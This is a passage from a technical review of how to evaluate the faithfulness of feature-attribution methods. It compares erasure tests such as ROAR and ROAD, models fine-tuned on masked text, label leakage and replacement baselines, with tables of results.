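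They tested four methods on an LSTM with attention and on RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, and trained each model five times. SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, the bAbI tasks are artificial reading puzzles, and the two medical datasets consist of long health records. Each cell gives the RACU in per cent for the LSTM and then for RoBERTa:

| Dataset | Attention (LSTM only) | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
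|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 / 26.1 | 28.0 / 18.6 | 37.8 / 32.9 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 / 25.4 | 28.4 / 16.9 | 32.5 / 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 / 50.7 | −10.7 / 41.0 | −13.9 / 56.7 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 / 57.9 | 33.7 / 53.4 | 11.4 / 26.1 |
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 / 18.2 | 0.8 / 8.8 | 4.9 / 12.5 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 52.1 | 59.1 / 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 / 57.8 | 66.7 / 48.1 | 34.6 / 42.0 |
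| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 / 34.0 | 53.9 / 22.4 | 25.9 / −27.9 |

No method has the highest score for every dataset and model. Integrated gradients has the highest score on SNLI for RoBERTa and the lowest for the LSTM. Attention has the highest score on five of the eight datasets for the LSTM, although it hardly distinguished the decisive articles in the altered beer reviews. Some differences are uncertain, especially on Anemia and bAbI-3, where scores varied widely between training runs.

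The film reviews allow an indirect comparison with planted shortcuts. When Bastings and colleagues planted tokens in film reviews, the size of the gradient did better than integrated gradients on BERT. On ordinary film reviews, integrated gradients scores higher than the gradient on RoBERTa. The two tests would lead a developer to choose different methods, though they may not contradict each other, because the studies used different models and calculated the gradients differently.

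The size of each step also affects the results. Madsen and colleagues normally masked 10% of the tokens at a time, which can remove many tokens before the scores are updated. With integrated gradients on the diabetes records, RoBERTa's performance was 65% after they masked about 51 tokens at once, but 55% after they masked ten tokens one by one. The general conclusions held when they masked one token at a time, but this requires a new model for every token.

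### Training a model to accept missing words

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar avoid repeated retraining by fine-tuning the model on masked texts, so that the masked texts in an erasure test resemble its training data. They mask half of the texts in each training batch, with a random masking rate between 0% and 100% for each text, and leave the other half complete. They call the result a faithfulness measurable model because researchers can run an erasure test on the model itself.

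The extra masking should not make the model worse at its usual task. Across 16 datasets, models fine-tuned this way performed as well on complete texts as ordinary models, although they needed roughly twice as many passes through the data. On completely masked texts, where only the length remains, they did as well as always guessing the most common label, while ordinary models did worse.

The words an attribution method selects may form different patterns from random masks, so the researchers also run a statistical test called MaSF. It records the distribution of the model's internal activations on randomly masked validation texts, then calculates how unusual the activations are when the attribution method chooses the masks. It combines the results into a p-value for the whole test set. A value below 5% indicates out-of-distribution inputs. A higher value can't prove that the inputs are in-distribution,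 but the new models consistently passed, except on a few datasets at 100% masking.

The erasure test then works like Recursive ROAR without the retraining. These are the RACU scores for RoBERTa on two of the datasets, in per cent, with signed and absolute versions of a method listed separately:

| Method | SST2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4 | 96.3 |
| Gradient times input, absolute | 23.5 | 92.0 |
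| Gradient times input, signed | −12.2 | 65.7 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 45.3 | 98.3 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6 | 136.3 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 54.9 | 96.3 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | 136.0 |
| Beam search | 187.3 | 139.2 |

Leave-one-out masks one word at a time and records the change in the output. Beam search looks for the masking order that lowers performance fastest. Methods that mask words generally did best across the 16 datasets, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar expected, because masking a word no longer creates an unfamiliar input. The gradient-based methods also scored higher than they had under Recursive ROAR, but the models and tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

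Scores above 100% are possible because a signed method can remove only the words that support the correct label. The remaining words then push the model towards the wrong label, so it does worse than with no words at all. Signed and absolute scores are therefore not directly comparable. The high score for beam search is also partly circular, since the method optimises the quantity that the test measures. *Learn to Rank* (2026) goes further by training an attribution method for images directly on erasure scores, so those scores are no longer independent evidence that the method is faithful.

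The approach can't test a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way. It may also change which features the model relies on. Training on partly masked reviews encourages a model to learn both "great" and "fun", while an ordinary model could rely on just one of them. The results therefore apply to the model trained this way, which is fine if the developer deploys that model.

The method also depends on a mask token, which most models that generate text lack. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that erasure tests on such models can remove different amounts of information for different attribution methods, and proposes adjusting the scores for the expected information loss. *F-Fidelity* (2024) also uses fine-tuning to reduce the effect of unfamiliar inputs, on several types of data.

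### Labels that leak through the gaps

Retraining creates a new problem because the pattern of missing features can reveal the label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a task in which a model must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good method highlights the object, which ROAR then replaces with grey. The retrained model can still solve the task by looking for the grey patch, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the good method a bad score.

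They measured this leakage on CIFAR-10 by training a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one version of integrated gradients, compared with 85% for a network trained on complete images. In terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, the relation is

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x'),$$

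where $x'$ is the altered image, $C$ the class and $M$ the mask. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixels reveal, and $I(M;C)$ is what the mask reveals. If every missing pixel is the same grey, the mask is visible in the image and the last term is zero, so nothing offsets the leak.

Their remedy, ROAD, makes the gaps harder to see. It fills in each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving a weight of 1/6 to each adjacent pixel and 1/12 to each diagonal one, and adds a little noise. They then compared two orders of removal, which should produce similar rankings of the methods:

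| Rankings compared | Correlation with a fixed colour | Correlation with neighbour averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Retrained and original model, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained and original model, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD omits retraining because it hardly changed the rankings once the gaps were less visible. Testing one method took about 33 seconds instead of more than an hour. The higher correlations show that the test is more consistent, but it could still rank methods incorrectly.

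Masking words in text can leak labels as well. Suppose "and" appears in 60 of 100 positive reviews and 40 of 100 negative ones, so it predicts the label with 60% accuracy. Attribution scores in these tests usually explain the correct label, so a method may highlight "and" only in the positive reviews. Once the highlighted words are masked, "and" remains only in negative reviews. A model that labels those 40 reviews negative and the rest positive is right on 140 of 200, so masking has raised the accuracy from 60% to 70%.

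Madsen and colleagues argue that in their test this problem can only make a method look less faithful than it is. Tests that keep the highlighted words and remove the rest can make a method look more faithful than it is. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a discharge note saying that a patient "denies chest pain". The patient's chance of returning to hospital might be 55%, but without the word "denies" it might look like 80%. If the patient did return, the method scores higher for leaving out evidence against the correct answer.

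Explaining the predicted label instead of the correct one prevents the correct label from leaking on average, although the explanation can still make the prediction look too certain. Jethani and colleagues also train a single evaluation model on randomly masked inputs, so it can't learn the pattern of any particular method's masks. Fine-tuning with random masks protects a faithfulness measurable model in a similar way.

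### Blurred maps and replacement values

The shape of the removed area can affect the score even if it doesn't reveal the label. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two pixel rankings that ignore the model. One removes scattered random pixels, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same size. After they removed half of each bird photograph and retrained, accuracy was 71% with scattered pixels removed and 28% with the rectangle removed. The retrained model can use neighbouring pixels to make up for scattered gaps, but not for the loss of a whole part such as the bird's head.

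Blurring a map makes the removed areas more compact. Across three datasets, nine types of map and three removal rates, a simple blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Blurring can't add information about the model, so Song and colleagues conclude that a better score doesn't necessarily mean a more informative map. This is right, but a blur may also smooth out noise and make the information already in the map more useful. The random rectangle is stronger evidence of bias because it contained no information about the model. The bias may also partly explain why VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad did well, since Hooker and colleagues report that these methods tended to remove whole objects.

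Without retraining, the replacement value matters as well. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that different values favour different methods even for linear models. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2$ at the input (1, 5). The test can set a feature to zero or add random noise between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 on average:

| Change to a feature | Effect through $x_1$ | Effect through $x_2$ | More important feature |
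|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to zero | 2 | 5 | $x_2$ |
| Add noise | 1 on average | 0.5 on average | $x_1$ |

Gradient times input ranks $x_2$ first and the gradient ranks $x_1$ first, so each method looks correct with one replacement and wrong with the other. In tests on ImageNet models with 11 types of replacement, the ranking of attribution methods varied greatly with the replacement in the deletion test, which removes the most important pixels from a complete image. The rankings were more stable in the insertion test, which adds those pixels to a blank image. However, about 80% of the insertion score came from images far out of distribution, so the stability of these rankings is not very reassuring.

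Picard and colleagues found that replacements that removed more information tended to create less familiar images. A generative model can fill gaps realistically, but it may restore the evidence the test was meant to remove. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model will probably fill the gap with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead search for an image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer and use its pixels as replacements. This gave a better compromise, but each network needs its own image. This trade-off doesn't arise in a backdoor test, because the clean pixels are available.

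### Comparing the two kinds of test

Few studies run erasure tests and known-answer tests on the same model. *AttributionLab* did so with hand-built networks and found limited agreement between the insertion test and the known answers. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) found that deletion scores could disagree with a mathematical property that the attributions should have, but notes that proving the deletion score wrong would require an independent ground truth.

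*endoExplain* (2026) compares deletion with overlap for five variants of Grad-CAM on classifiers of colonoscopy images. It measures overlap with the lesion rather than with a planted feature, so the overlap reflects plausibility. On 1,000 images, Eigen-CAM had the best overlap, but removing the areas it highlighted raised the logit by 0.192 on average instead of lowering it. Removing random areas lowered the logit by 0.562, more than removing the areas highlighted by any of the five methods did. A developer who looked only at overlap would have missed these results. They don't show which measure is right, especially since removing random areas can also create images unlike those in the training data.

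Other work suggests that deletion and insertion are not a neutral standard. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that valid methods are often hard to tell from random maps using existing tests of this kind. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd method that scores better than leading methods on existing measures.

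Erasure tests also define importance differently, usually as lost performance, so they can miss features that change only the model's confidence. The difference is greater when the aim is to find shortcuts, because a shortcut often duplicates genuine evidence. If a hospital tag and the lungs both predict pneumonia and ROAR removes the tag, the new model learns to use the lungs, and accuracy may hardly change. An attribution method that correctly identified the tag as important to the original model would then score poorly. Recursive ROAR would remove the lungs next, but it would then be evaluating explanations of a different model. Planted-shortcut tests with randomly reassigned labels avoid this problem.

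### Choosing a test by purpose

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that the choice should depend on what the explanation claims about the model and how people will use it. The paper compares several tests, including two common ones for text. Sufficiency measures how much confidence the model loses when it sees only the highlighted words, and comprehensiveness measures how much it loses without them. The tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. In "the film was great fun", highlighting only "great" is sufficient but not comprehensive, because the model can still tell from "fun" that the review is positive. This explanation suits someone who wants one adequate reason, but not someone who wants to know everything that could have produced the prediction.

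For the purposes discussed so far, these are reasonable choices:

| Purpose | Test | Important check |
|---|---|---|
| Find software errors and poor default settings | Hand-built network | The answer key and the method use the same baseline |
| Choose a method for finding a particular type of shortcut | Shortcut planted in a copy of the training data, with reassigned labels | Compare with a balanced control and measure residual dependence |
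| See whether a method explains a sudden change in the prediction | Backdoored model with clean pixels restored | Measure the output as well as the overlap with the trigger |
| Compare methods on natural evidence for one task and model design | Recursive ROAR | Look for accuracy that rises as more features disappear |
| Test explanations of a text classifier that is still to be trained | Fine-tuning with random masks | Deploy the same model and test for out-of-distribution inputs |
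| Compare methods on a finished image model | Deletion with several replacement values, including neighbour averages | Compare with random pixels and random rectangles |
| Confirm a suspected shortcut in a real model | Change the suspected feature directly | Keep the altered inputs realistic |
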